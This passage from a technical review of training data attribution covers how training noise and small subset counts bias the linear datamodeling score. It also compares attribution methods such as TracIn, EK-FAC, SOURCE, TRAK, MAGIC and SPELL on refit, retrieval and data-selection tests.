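where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average noise of the $R$ refits. The noise averages to zero for every subset, so it does not change the covariance with the predictions:

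$$\operatorname{Cov}(G,\bar f)=\operatorname{Cov}(G,F).$$

However, it does increase the variance of the observed outputs. If $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F$ across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the noise variance of one refit, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

If $r=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ is the noise-to-signal ratio, Pearson's formula then gives

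$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+r/R}} .$$

Training randomness lowers the measured correlation, an effect called attenuation that Charles Spearman described in 1904. Testing on more subsets doesn't remove it, because that only makes the estimate of the lowered correlation more precise.

Vary and colleagues estimated $r$ for three models, using random halves of the training data. The table gives the median $r$ over test examples and the share of the true correlation that remains at that value:

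| Model and data | $r$ | One seed | Two seeds | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 47% | 61% | 77% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 91% | 96% |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 96% | 98% |

On CIFAR-10, a method that perfectly predicted the average output for every subset would score only about 0.47 with one seed, and 0.92 even with 20 seeds.

The CIFAR-10 network started from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 started from pretrained ones. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that this explains at least part of the difference. The low ratios for the two language models reflect only the randomness of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. Repeating pretraining too could add much more noise.

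The ratio $r$ also depends on how many examples the experimenter removes. If the effects of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were additive and the noise stayed the same, removing a random 1 per cent instead of a random half would reduce the signal variance about 25-fold and raise $r$ from 3.43 to about 87. The correlation measured with one seed would then be only 11 per cent of the true correlation. If the experimenter removed a single image, $r$ would be about 43,000. Consistent with this, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the LDS drops significantly when each subset leaves out only one example.

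### Subtracting the noise

Refits with different seeds on the same subset show how large the noise is, so an experimenter can correct for it. Vary and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Refit the model on each of $M$ subsets with at least two seeds.
2. For each subset, compute the average output and the variance between seeds.
3. Average these variances over the subsets to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
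4. Compute the variance of the average outputs across subsets and subtract the estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The result estimates $\sigma_F^2$.
5. Divide the covariance between predictions and average outputs by the standard deviation of the predictions and the square root of the estimated $\sigma_F^2$.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the predictions and the average outputs $F$ both have variance 1, and $r$ is 3.43. With two seeds, the observed outputs have a variance of $1+3.43/2$, or 2.715, so the uncorrected correlation is $0.5/\sqrt{2.715}$, about 0.30. Subtracting 1.715 from the variance restores the correlation to 0.5. In practice, all these quantities are estimates. With few subsets, the estimated signal variance can be negative, in which case the algorithm returns a correlation of zero.

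This gives a Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses Spearman's. If predictions and outputs are jointly normal, the conversion is

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac6\pi\arcsin\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}.$$

To test the correction, Vary and colleagues refitted ResNet-9 on 300 subsets with 40 seeds per subset, and BERT and GPT-2 each on 400 subsets with 20 seeds per subset. They published the outputs of all 28,000 refits. They then estimated scores from small samples of these refits and compared them with reference scores from held-out seeds. The uncorrected scores levelled off at about the values the attenuation formula predicts, while the corrected scores kept improving as the number of refits grew. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds.

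These reference scores are also corrected, because even the seeds set aside were too few to remove all the noise on CIFAR-10. The experiments therefore show that the corrected score from a few refits can match the corrected score from many, but they don't compare either with a noise-free score measured directly.

Researchers comparing a new method with published results may prefer the usual five-seed score, even though noise lowers it. They can estimate that score by using two seeds per subset to estimate the true correlation and $r$, then dividing the correlation by $\sqrt{1+r/5}$. This was as accurate as averaging five seeds and required half to one-fifth as many refits.

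### The bias from too few subsets

Spearman's correlation has another bias, which remains even without training noise. A subset's rank depends on how many other subsets have lower values. Spearman's correlation multiplies each subset's rank among the predictions by its rank among the outputs, and part of this product compares the subset with the same other subset in both lists. Those comparisons measure Kendall's correlation $\tau$, which depends only on how many pairs are in the same order in both lists, instead of Spearman's $\rho$.

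For $M$ subsets, the average value of the sample correlation $\hat\rho$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho]=\frac{(M-2)\,\rho+3\,\tau}{M+1}.$$

With four subsets, Kendall's correlation makes up 60 per cent of this mixture. For jointly normal data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.483 and $\tau$ is 0.333, so the expected score is only 0.393. With 32 subsets it is 0.469. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an unbiased alternative in 1948, which subtracts the sample value of Kendall's correlation:

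$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho-3\,\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

The bias matters for the LDS because researchers average the score over many test examples, which reduces random errors but not a bias shared across the examples. On CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over 2,000 test images, Vary and colleagues found that the unbiased formula was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary one was with 96. With four subsets, the unbiased formula's typical error was 3.2 per cent of the score from all 300 subsets.

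The four subsets still required 160 refits, because the experiment averaged each subset's output over 40 seeds. A score for a single test image would also be far less reliable with so few subsets, because there would be no other images to average over.

### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores can also contain noise, since they depend on which trained model supplies the gradients and sometimes on random approximations. Researchers often average the scores from several models, called an ensemble. If $c$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of the predictions from one member, the correlation for an ensemble of $E$ members is approximately the noise-free correlation divided by $\sqrt{1+c/E}$. The result for a small ensemble of $K$ members therefore gives a forecast for a larger one:

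$$\rho_E\approx\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}} .$$

To estimate $c$, Vary and colleagues subtract one member's predictions from another's. This cancels the signal the two members share, so the variance of the difference can be used to measure the noise. If $c$ were 4 and an ensemble of two members scored 0.30, the forecast for an ensemble of ten would be 0.44.

In tests, forecasts made from two members were usually within 0.008 of the scores measured for larger ensembles. TRAK with one model per member was noisier, so its forecast on CIFAR-10 needed five members.

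The correction for training noise accounts for noise in the refits, which makes the test less accurate. It leaves the attribution scores unchanged because noise in those scores makes the predictions themselves less accurate. A user who can use only one attribution model will get the accuracy of one model, even if an ensemble of 30 predicts much better.

### Where the assumptions strain

The correction assumes that the refits' seeds are independent of each other and of the randomness in the attribution scores. The GPT-2 experiment instead used the same 20 seeds for every subset. If a seed raises the output by the same amount for all subsets, the correlation doesn't change. Vary and colleagues removed such shifts before estimating the noise, but shared seeds can still make the results for different subsets depend on each other.

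Converting Pearson correlations to Spearman ones assumes joint normality. As more seeds were averaged, the data moved closer to a normal distribution on CIFAR-10, remained non-normal for BERT, and moved further from normal for GPT-2. The conversion still worked well on average, with discrepancies below 0.006 in all 220 settings tested, but it may be less accurate for other models.

In their experiments, they also capped the correction so that it removes at most three quarters of the observed variance, which means it can at most double a correlation. If $r/R$ is above 3, some attenuation can remain, so the noisiest test examples may still score too low.

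### Dividing a fixed number of refits

An experimenter who can afford $N$ refits has to divide them between $M$ subsets and $R$ seeds, with $N=MR$. Without the correction, Vary and colleagues' bound on the error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac RN}+\frac rR .$$

For a fixed number of refits $N$, using more seeds per subset reduces the second term but leaves fewer subsets, which increases the first. The best number of seeds per subset grows in proportion to $r^{2/3}N^{1/3}$. The error then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many refits.

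With the correction, the number of seeds, $R$, can stay fixed and the error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes only four times as many refits. Their bound on the error is proportional to $(1+r/R)\sqrt{R/N}$, which is smallest when $R$ equals $r$. For CIFAR-10 this means three or four seeds, but the bound is only about 4 per cent higher with two. For BERT and GPT-2, $r$ is below 1, so two seeds are best, because the correction needs at least two.

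*TRAK* used 500 refits for each dataset, with five seeds on each of 100 subsets. With the correction, 250 subsets with two seeds each would usually use the same computation better. If the experimenter removes only a few examples at a time, $r$ is much larger and, by the bound, more seeds per subset are better. A small pilot with two seeds per subset can give a rough estimate of $r$ before the main experiment.

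Published tests use widely different numbers of seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* used 100 seeds per subset for small regression tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and five for language models, and reports that scores rose with more seeds. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used three seeds on each of 64 subsets. With the CIFAR-10 noise ratio, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score 0.24 with one seed, 0.34 with three, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with 20. One paper may therefore report a higher score than another only because it used more seeds.

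Comparing methods on the same refits is safer, because for any one test example, noise lowers the expected Pearson correlation of every method by the same factor. Deng and colleagues repeated their LDS tests with five independent sets of subsets and found small error bars for most methods. But error bars don't show how much noise lowers the correlations, because repeated tests with the same number of seeds all share the same bias.

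Training noise is only one reason why scores differ between experiments. EK-FAC, an influence-function method with an approximate Hessian, scored 0.464 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 in Vary and colleagues' five-seed test but 0.257 in Quirke and colleagues' test. With the noise ratio of 0.39, using one seed instead of five would lower the first score only to about 0.41. The rest of the gap must have other causes. For example, the batch size was 8 in one experiment and 64 in the other, and Vary and colleagues averaged attribution scores from ten models.

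## How well do current methods predict refits of deep networks?

The main attribution methods for deep networks differ in how much of the training run they use. Influence functions use only the finished model, while MAGIC follows the effect of every example through every training step. MAGIC predicts almost perfectly how one particular network would have changed if a random 1 per cent of its training data had been left out. Older methods score far lower on the same test, but they are designed to predict an average over many training runs, which may explain part of the gap.

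### Following an example through training

Gradient descent moves a network's parameters a short way down the gradient of the loss, again and again. At step $t$, training example $i$ contributes $-\eta_t\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$ to the movement, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. This changes the measured quantity $f$ by about $-\eta_t\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these immediate changes. The usual version saves computation by using only a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, and predicts that removing the example will change $f$ by

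$$\sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla f(\theta_c)^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta_c),$$

where $\eta_c$ is the total learning rate of the steps that checkpoint $c$ represents.

TracIn ignores what later training does to each change. If one example pushes a parameter too far, later steps on other examples partly pull it back. A small displacement $\delta$ of the parameters becomes $(I-\eta H)\,\delta$ after one more step, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. To first order, the effect of removing the example is therefore

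$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Computing this sum is called unrolling, and until recently it took too much memory for large networks. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest network that anyone had unrolled exactly by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

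MAGIC makes exact unrolling practical by working backwards. It starts with the gradient of $f$ at the final parameters. For each training step, from last to first, it reloads the parameters and the batch, records how the final value of $f$ depends on the weight of each example in the batch, and carries the gradient back through the step. One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for one test example. The algorithm stores only $O(\log T)$ states and recomputes the others when it needs them. Quirke and colleagues added a version that stores about $\sqrt T$ states and recomputes less.

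An influence function avoids retraining, but the Hessian of a large network is too big to use directly. One layer of GPT-2 has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, which makes about 2.4 million weights, so the Hessian of that layer would have 5.6 trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces it with two smaller matrices that have about 10 million entries in total. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC takes its main directions from these matrices and then measures the curvature along each direction separately. It sets the curvature between different layers to zero and, like the influence function, assumes that training has reached a minimum.

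SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, is a compromise between an influence function and full unrolling. It divides training into a few segments and treats the Hessian and the gradient of each example as constant within a segment. Suppose a segment has $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the segment multiplies the example's average gradient by

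$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and each later segment shrinks the result by its own factor $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. Where the curvature is high, the fraction is close to $1/\sigma$, as in an influence function. Where it is low, the fraction is close to $\eta K$, because training has not had time to settle in that direction. A damped influence function with damping $1/(\eta K)$ behaves in much the same way, so the derivation also gives a reason for damping and a value for it.

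SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. It needs about as much computation as an influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints, typically six. It can handle a network that stopped training early or one that trained on two datasets in turn. In the second case, an influence function would assume that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. SOURCE's errors come from the factored approximation of the curvature and from treating each segment of training as uniform.

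The ten-feature model shows how these approximations differ. Suppose we train it from zero by gradient descent with very small steps and want to predict the effect of leaving out one point. We stop training either when every parameter reaches 0.5 or after about 14 times as long, when the parameters have settled.

| Method | Training stops at 0.5 | Training settles |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, using every step | −0.0520 | −0.1736 |
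| Influence function | −0.0455 | −0.0083 |
| SOURCE, three segments | −0.0344 | −0.0083 |
| Exact unrolling | −0.0342 | −0.0083 |
| Refit from zero for the same time | −0.0355 | −0.0091 |

TracIn's estimate keeps growing as long as training continues, because the point's gradient never reaches zero and the formula doesn't account for the other points pulling the parameter back. The influence function is nearly right only after training has settled. With only one segment, SOURCE would predict −0.0158 for the settled model, because it would average the large early gradients with the small late ones.

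### TRAK's projection and ensembles

TRAK also starts from the finished network. It linearises the log-odds margin, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose features are gradients. A network with 124 million parameters would have 124 million such features, so TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to a few thousand numbers. If $\phi_i$ is the shrunken gradient of training example $i$, $\Phi$ is the matrix with one such row per training example, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class, then the score of example $i$ for test example $q$ is

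$$\tau_i(q)=\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The random matrix approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, but it adds noise. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compares the true influence of training points with the result of each step in the approximation. Linearising the model and approximating the removal of a point largely preserved the ranking. When the projection was severe, it caused most of the error, because a training point identical to the test point could then score no higher than an unrelated one. However, on CIFAR-2, a two-class version of CIFAR-10, *TRAK* reports that the LDS rose and then fell as the number of projected dimensions increased, possibly because a larger matrix is harder to invert reliably.

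TRAK reduces its noise by averaging over separately trained networks. With a single network, it had an LDS of 0.096 on CIFAR-2, still higher than the LDS of every earlier gradient-based method in that comparison. The best TRAK results come from averaging over up to 100 networks.

### Optimisers and learning rates

The unrolling formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with the AdamW optimiser, which sets each step using running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Leaving out an example also changes those averages, which affects later steps.

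Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version of unrolling that follows AdamW's updates. They left an example out of a single training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the actual change in loss with the predictions of the plain and AdamW versions. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 with the plain version to 0.84 with the AdamW version. For a convolutional network on MNIST at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, it rose from 0.12 to 0.51.

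Even the formula for the right optimiser predicted poorly at high learning rates. On the same MNIST network, the AdamW formula's correlation fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to 0.09 at $10^{-3}$. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation, which is worse when each step is large and when many steps follow the removal. These correlations are not comparable with the LDS, because they concern removing one appearance of one example, not a group from the whole run.

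MAGIC differentiates the optimiser's actual updates, so it has no such mismatch. But it still extrapolates linearly and needs training to be smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work. For the language models, they added a positive constant inside a square root in the optimiser's update to stop the derivatives from blowing up. MAGIC's accuracy was therefore measured on training procedures adjusted to suit it.

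### Measured scores

Published LDS scores come from very different tests. The table gives some of the main results.

| Test | Method | Model and training data | Share removed | Refits | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary and colleagues | EK-FAC, ten models averaged | GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 50% | 400 subsets, five seeds each | 0.464 |
| Quirke and colleagues | TrackStar | GPT-2, WikiText | not stated | 400 | 0.184 |
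| Quirke and colleagues | EK-FAC | GPT-2, WikiText | not stated | 400 | 0.257 |
| Quirke and colleagues | SOURCE | GPT-2, WikiText | not stated | 400 | 0.387 |
| Quirke and colleagues | MAGIC | GPT-2, WikiText | not stated | 400 | 0.983 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Earlier methods | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | number not stated, fixed seed | 0.25 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | number not stated, fixed seed | 0.96 |
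| Ilyas and Engstrom | MAGIC | Gemma-2B, instruction data | 1% | number not stated, fixed seed | 0.97 |

TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients so it can search very large training sets. The GPT-2 and Gemma-2B results are all for fine-tuning. Gemma-2B is a language model with about two billion parameters, but Ilyas and Engstrom trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the fixed original weights. They measured the loss on 32 multiple-choice exam questions, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. None of these scores measures how well any method predicts the effect of removing text from a language model's pretraining data.

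MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms on randomly chosen test examples. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot.

Training noise lowers the first score in the table slightly. With the noise ratio of 0.39 that Vary and colleagues estimated for GPT-2, the correction for five seeds would raise the score from 0.464 to about 0.48. So EK-FAC gets only part of the ranking right, even when it averages over ten models and only has to predict the average refit.

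### Is the comparison fair to the older methods?

Ilyas and Engstrom's refits all repeat the same deterministic training run that MAGIC differentiates. TRAK and EK-FAC usually average over several networks to predict what a new one would do, and SOURCE's derivation averages over the order of the training data.

A method that predicts the average effect perfectly could still score badly on this test. Suppose each removal changes the network's loss by an amount common to all seeds plus an unrelated amount specific to the seed used. If the common part accounts for a share $s$ of the variance across removals, the method's predictions have a correlation of $\sqrt s$ with the actual changes. With $s$ at about 6 per cent, it would score only 0.25. Nobody seems to have measured $s$ for this network, so we can't tell from the 0.25 on CIFAR-10 how well the older methods predict the average.

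The older methods probably have substantial errors of their own, even if the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 exaggerates them. EK-FAC's noise-corrected score is about 0.48 on a test of average refits, a target that does not put it at a disadvantage. MAGIC's lead is also very large on GPT-2, even though those results come from fine-tuning, where runs with different seeds stay closer together.

A fair comparison would average every method's predictions over several seeds and score them against averaged refits on the same subsets. This would take a lot of compute, because MAGIC would need a separate backward pass for every seed as well as for every test example.

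MAGIC needs one backward pass per test image, which takes three to five times as long as training the network once. For one CIFAR-10 test image, this took about 15 minutes on a single GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. However, their running time hardly grows with the number of test images, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to it, so fifty images would take MAGIC as long as 150 to 250 training runs. For investigating a single wrong answer, MAGIC is both faster and more accurate.

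### Larger removals and clusters

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its linear approximation has to extrapolate further. Ilyas and Engstrom found nearly perfect scores when 1 per cent of the data was removed and lower scores at 20 per cent. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured the decline more precisely, with 300 refits at each removal size. For a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 when a random 1 per cent was removed and 0.78 when 5 per cent was. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

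The difference is plausible because the language model took 256 small steps from a pretrained starting point, so its parameters probably didn't move far enough for the curvature to matter. The image network took 2,000 much larger steps from random weights. High scores on fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence about training from scratch. Vary and colleagues removed half the data, but neither of the other teams did, so MAGIC's scores and the usual LDS scores for older methods are for removals of different sizes.

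All of these tests used random subsets, and exact differentiation does not prevent the errors that come from removing a cluster of similar points. On the settled ten-feature model, MAGIC would give the same scores as the influence function, so it would underestimate the effect of removing all ten points of one feature by just as much. A method could therefore score 0.96 on random subsets and still badly mispredict the effect of removing a supplier whose data is unlike the rest.

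Removing the highest-scoring training examples comes closest to testing concentrated groups. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports such a test on 100 correctly classified test examples. For each one, the researchers removed the highest-scoring training examples, retrained, and checked whether the new networks misclassified it. SOURCE was better than the other methods at finding groups whose removal caused misclassification.

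Quirke and colleagues did something similar with MAGIC on a language model of seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from texts related to biosecurity, and scored each token by its effect on a biosecurity exam. Retraining without the top 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on the exam by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10 per cent raised it by 0.003. MAGIC clearly found tokens that mattered, but the experiment compared two refits, so it doesn't show whether MAGIC would have predicted the 0.062.

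### Fewer backward passes for many test examples

Explaining 500 predictions with MAGIC would take 500 backward passes. Chen and colleagues use the linearity of differentiation to reduce this number. Let $Y$ be the matrix of exact influence scores, with one row per test example and one column per training example. A backward pass that starts from the gradient of one test example returns one row of $Y$. If it starts from a weighted sum of several test gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of the corresponding rows of $Y$.

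The method makes a limited number of such measurements, say 50, and approximates each row of $Y$ by the closest combination of them. Finding that combination requires the row's inner product with each measurement, even though the row itself is unknown. One forward pass through training per measurement gives these products for all test examples at once, so the total computation depends on the number of measurements and hardly at all on the number of test examples.

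The remaining choice is which weighted sums to measure, and Chen and colleagues offer two rules for it. MAGE is designed to reconstruct $Y$ with the smallest total squared error. SPELL gives every test example equal importance, as the LDS does. The table shows the LDS for 500 test examples, averaged over ten training runs for CIFAR-10 and four for the stories.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed |
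|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |

SPELL keeps about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the backward passes. Better measurements could improve on this only a little. Chen and colleagues computed an approximation that used the full matrix $Y$, with each row scaled to equal length, to choose the 100 best directions, and it reached 0.52 on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the training data removed. The influence scores of different test images evidently have too little in common to compress well. SPELL did better with half as many passes as test images, averaging about 0.70 for 1,000 images.

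MAGE's LDS was low even though, with 500 passes for those 1,000 images, its relative error in reconstructing $Y$ was only 0.0045. This happened because the rows of $Y$ differ in length by more than eight orders of magnitude. The longest quarter held 99.2 per cent of the total squared length, so a method could reconstruct $Y$ with little overall error while getting the rows for most images wrong. MAGE's LDS was 0.92 for the quarter of images with the longest rows and 0.35 for the quarter with the shortest. SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59. The short rows probably belong mostly to images that the network classifies confidently and correctly, because Chen and colleagues measured the test loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes for such images.

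A user who cares about only some test examples may do better to compute exact scores for those. Chen and colleagues spent 100 passes running MAGIC on 100 individual images and used the results to approximate the other 400, which gave an average LDS of 0.34. Since MAGIC scores 0.91 on the 100 images, the other 400 must average only about 0.20. SPELL's average of 0.45 is higher, but still not accurate enough to show what caused any particular prediction.

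### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a model, called a policy, learns from the results of its own actions. Removing some of its experience changes the policy, and the changed policy then collects different experience. A refit therefore has to gather new data as well as train on it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended unrolling to this case. If $\Delta$ is the displacement of the parameters due to a missing record, each later step updates it by

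$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=A\,\Delta+B\,\Delta_0 .$$

The matrix $A$ is the factor $I-\eta H$ from ordinary unrolling, $\Delta_0$ is the displacement at the start of the current round of data collection, and $B$ describes how the altered policy changes which data it collects.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, over two rounds of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, the number collected in one round, and retrained 32 times without each subset, letting the policy gather new data. The table gives the LDS with its standard error over three seeds.

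| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF without $B$ | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| RL-IF | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF predicts better than chance, but not well. Its lead over TracIn is less than two standard errors on either robot if the errors are independent, so three seeds are too few to confirm it. Liu and colleagues derived the formula for plain gradient descent, but both robots were trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. The results of Deng and colleagues suggest that this mismatch alone could have reduced accuracy considerably.

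The term for changes in data collection made no difference on the robots. It may matter more on FrozenLake, a small navigation game where the learning rate was 50 times as high. Liu and colleagues removed single records from the FrozenLake data and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs. The Pearson correlation between predicted and estimated effects was 0.69 for RL-IF with the term, 0.46 for RL-IF without it, and 0.54 for TracIn. The standard errors of the last two were both about 0.16.

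## What can be checked when refitting is too expensive?

An LDS test takes hundreds of refits. That is practical for fine-tuning GPT-2 on a small dataset, but nobody can afford to pretrain a large language model that many times. Even the cheaper ways of estimating the LDS don't help a developer who can afford only one run. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) considers it infeasible to scale such tests much further.

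When refitting the full model is too expensive, some researchers refit a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training instead. Others check whether a method finds documents that state a known fact, whether its scores help choose training data, or whether a trained model loses an ability after unlearning the highest-scoring examples.

### Refits of smaller models

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, a small enough amount that they could repeat the training. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences that contained the pattern. One pattern concerned words such as "anymore", which mostly appear in negative sentences. Removing all the sentences with this pattern lowered the largest model's accuracy on it from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent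 expected from guessing.

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered a model's Wikipedia training text, removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Their figures imply that the model trained on the full text knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in the text. The model trained on the filtered text got only 261 of these wrong, and it correctly answered about 160 others that the full model had missed. The researchers attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, but they trained with a single seed, so some of the gains and losses may be noise.

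Results from a small model may not carry over to a large one. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most influential examples differed between models in fine-tuning experiments on harmful advice. In a more encouraging case, described in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), Coalson and colleagues used a 160-million-parameter model to find the tokens that contributed most to toxic output. Suppressing those tokens during pretraining made models with up to a billion parameters four to ten times less toxic. All the models used the same text, though, so the result is weak evidence about other training data.

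### Finding documents that state a known fact

A retrieval test needs no refit if the experimenter already knows which documents taught the model a fact. Yu and colleagues ensured this by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They then asked the model about each fact in a format the documents had not used.

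The CATT benchmark changes one property of the training data at a time, such as redundancy (how many differently worded documents state each fact) or whether the data includes distractors, documents that imitate the format of the question but concern something else. If $N$ documents state a fact, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top $N$.

For the made-up functions, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout because the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

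Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the usual score averages over every token in a document, when only a few tokens state the fact. In one setting with distractors, the dot product of gradients scored 0.01. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 0.30, using log-odds gradients instead raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

Log-odds gradients also helped in the refitting test on an existing benchmark, which measured how far a model's factual accuracy fell after retraining without the highest-ranked documents. But keeping only the top ten tokens, which had helped a lot on CATT, changed these drops in accuracy by at most six points in either direction. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but better retrieval evidently doesn't guarantee a similar improvement in a removal test.

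Yu and colleagues argue that agreement with refits doesn't guarantee better retrieval, because training noise makes leave-one-out effects an unreliable target. Redundancy is another reason. If fifty documents state the same fact, a model refit without one of them would probably still learn it from the other forty-nine, so a method that predicted single removals perfectly would give all fifty a score near zero. A distractor might even have a larger effect, by teaching the model the format of the answer. A method with low recall on CATT therefore fails to find the sources of facts, but it may still predict the effects of refitting accurately.

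### Do influential examples have the expected properties?

Sindlinger and colleagues asked a similar question about ordinary text. They considered only test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item, they ranked training sentences by how much more each sentence influenced the correct version ("The boy hurt himself") than the incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"). They then counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern or fact in question.

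The best attribution method scored 86 per cent on sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent on reflexives such as "himself", where BM25 scored 100 per cent. On facts, the best attribution method scored 35 per cent on one set of texts and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

Many of the other sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". When K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, ranked Wikipedia sentences for facts linking two entities, 66 per cent of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the entities and 19 per cent mentioned both. Such sentences may have shaped the answer, for example by making a city's name more familiar to the model. Others probably ranked highly because the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text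 such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The refits show that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not which of the remaining sentences also mattered. A top-ten list with few expected examples could therefore mean that the attribution method is poor or that the expectation was wrong. Removing the unexpected sentences on the list and refitting would help show which.

### Choosing and filtering training data

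Jiao and colleagues argue that leave-one-out tests don't fully measure how useful a method is, so their benchmark evaluates methods on practical tasks. For pretraining, they use each method to select data for a model with a billion parameters, then train it for 200 more steps. In the later of two training stages, random selection gave an average accuracy of 49.83 per cent on seven tests. Gradient similarity and BM25 both gave 50.26 per cent, but gradient similarity took about eleven times as much computation. A classifier that rates the educational value of a text did best, with 50.63 per cent. Repeating a run with a different seed changed the average by no more than about 0.1 points, so these small differences are probably real.

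Another task hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. For the largest model, comparing the model's internal representations of the examples detected the unsafe ones with a score of 0.989 out of 1. LESS, an attribution method based on gradient similarity, scored 0.627.

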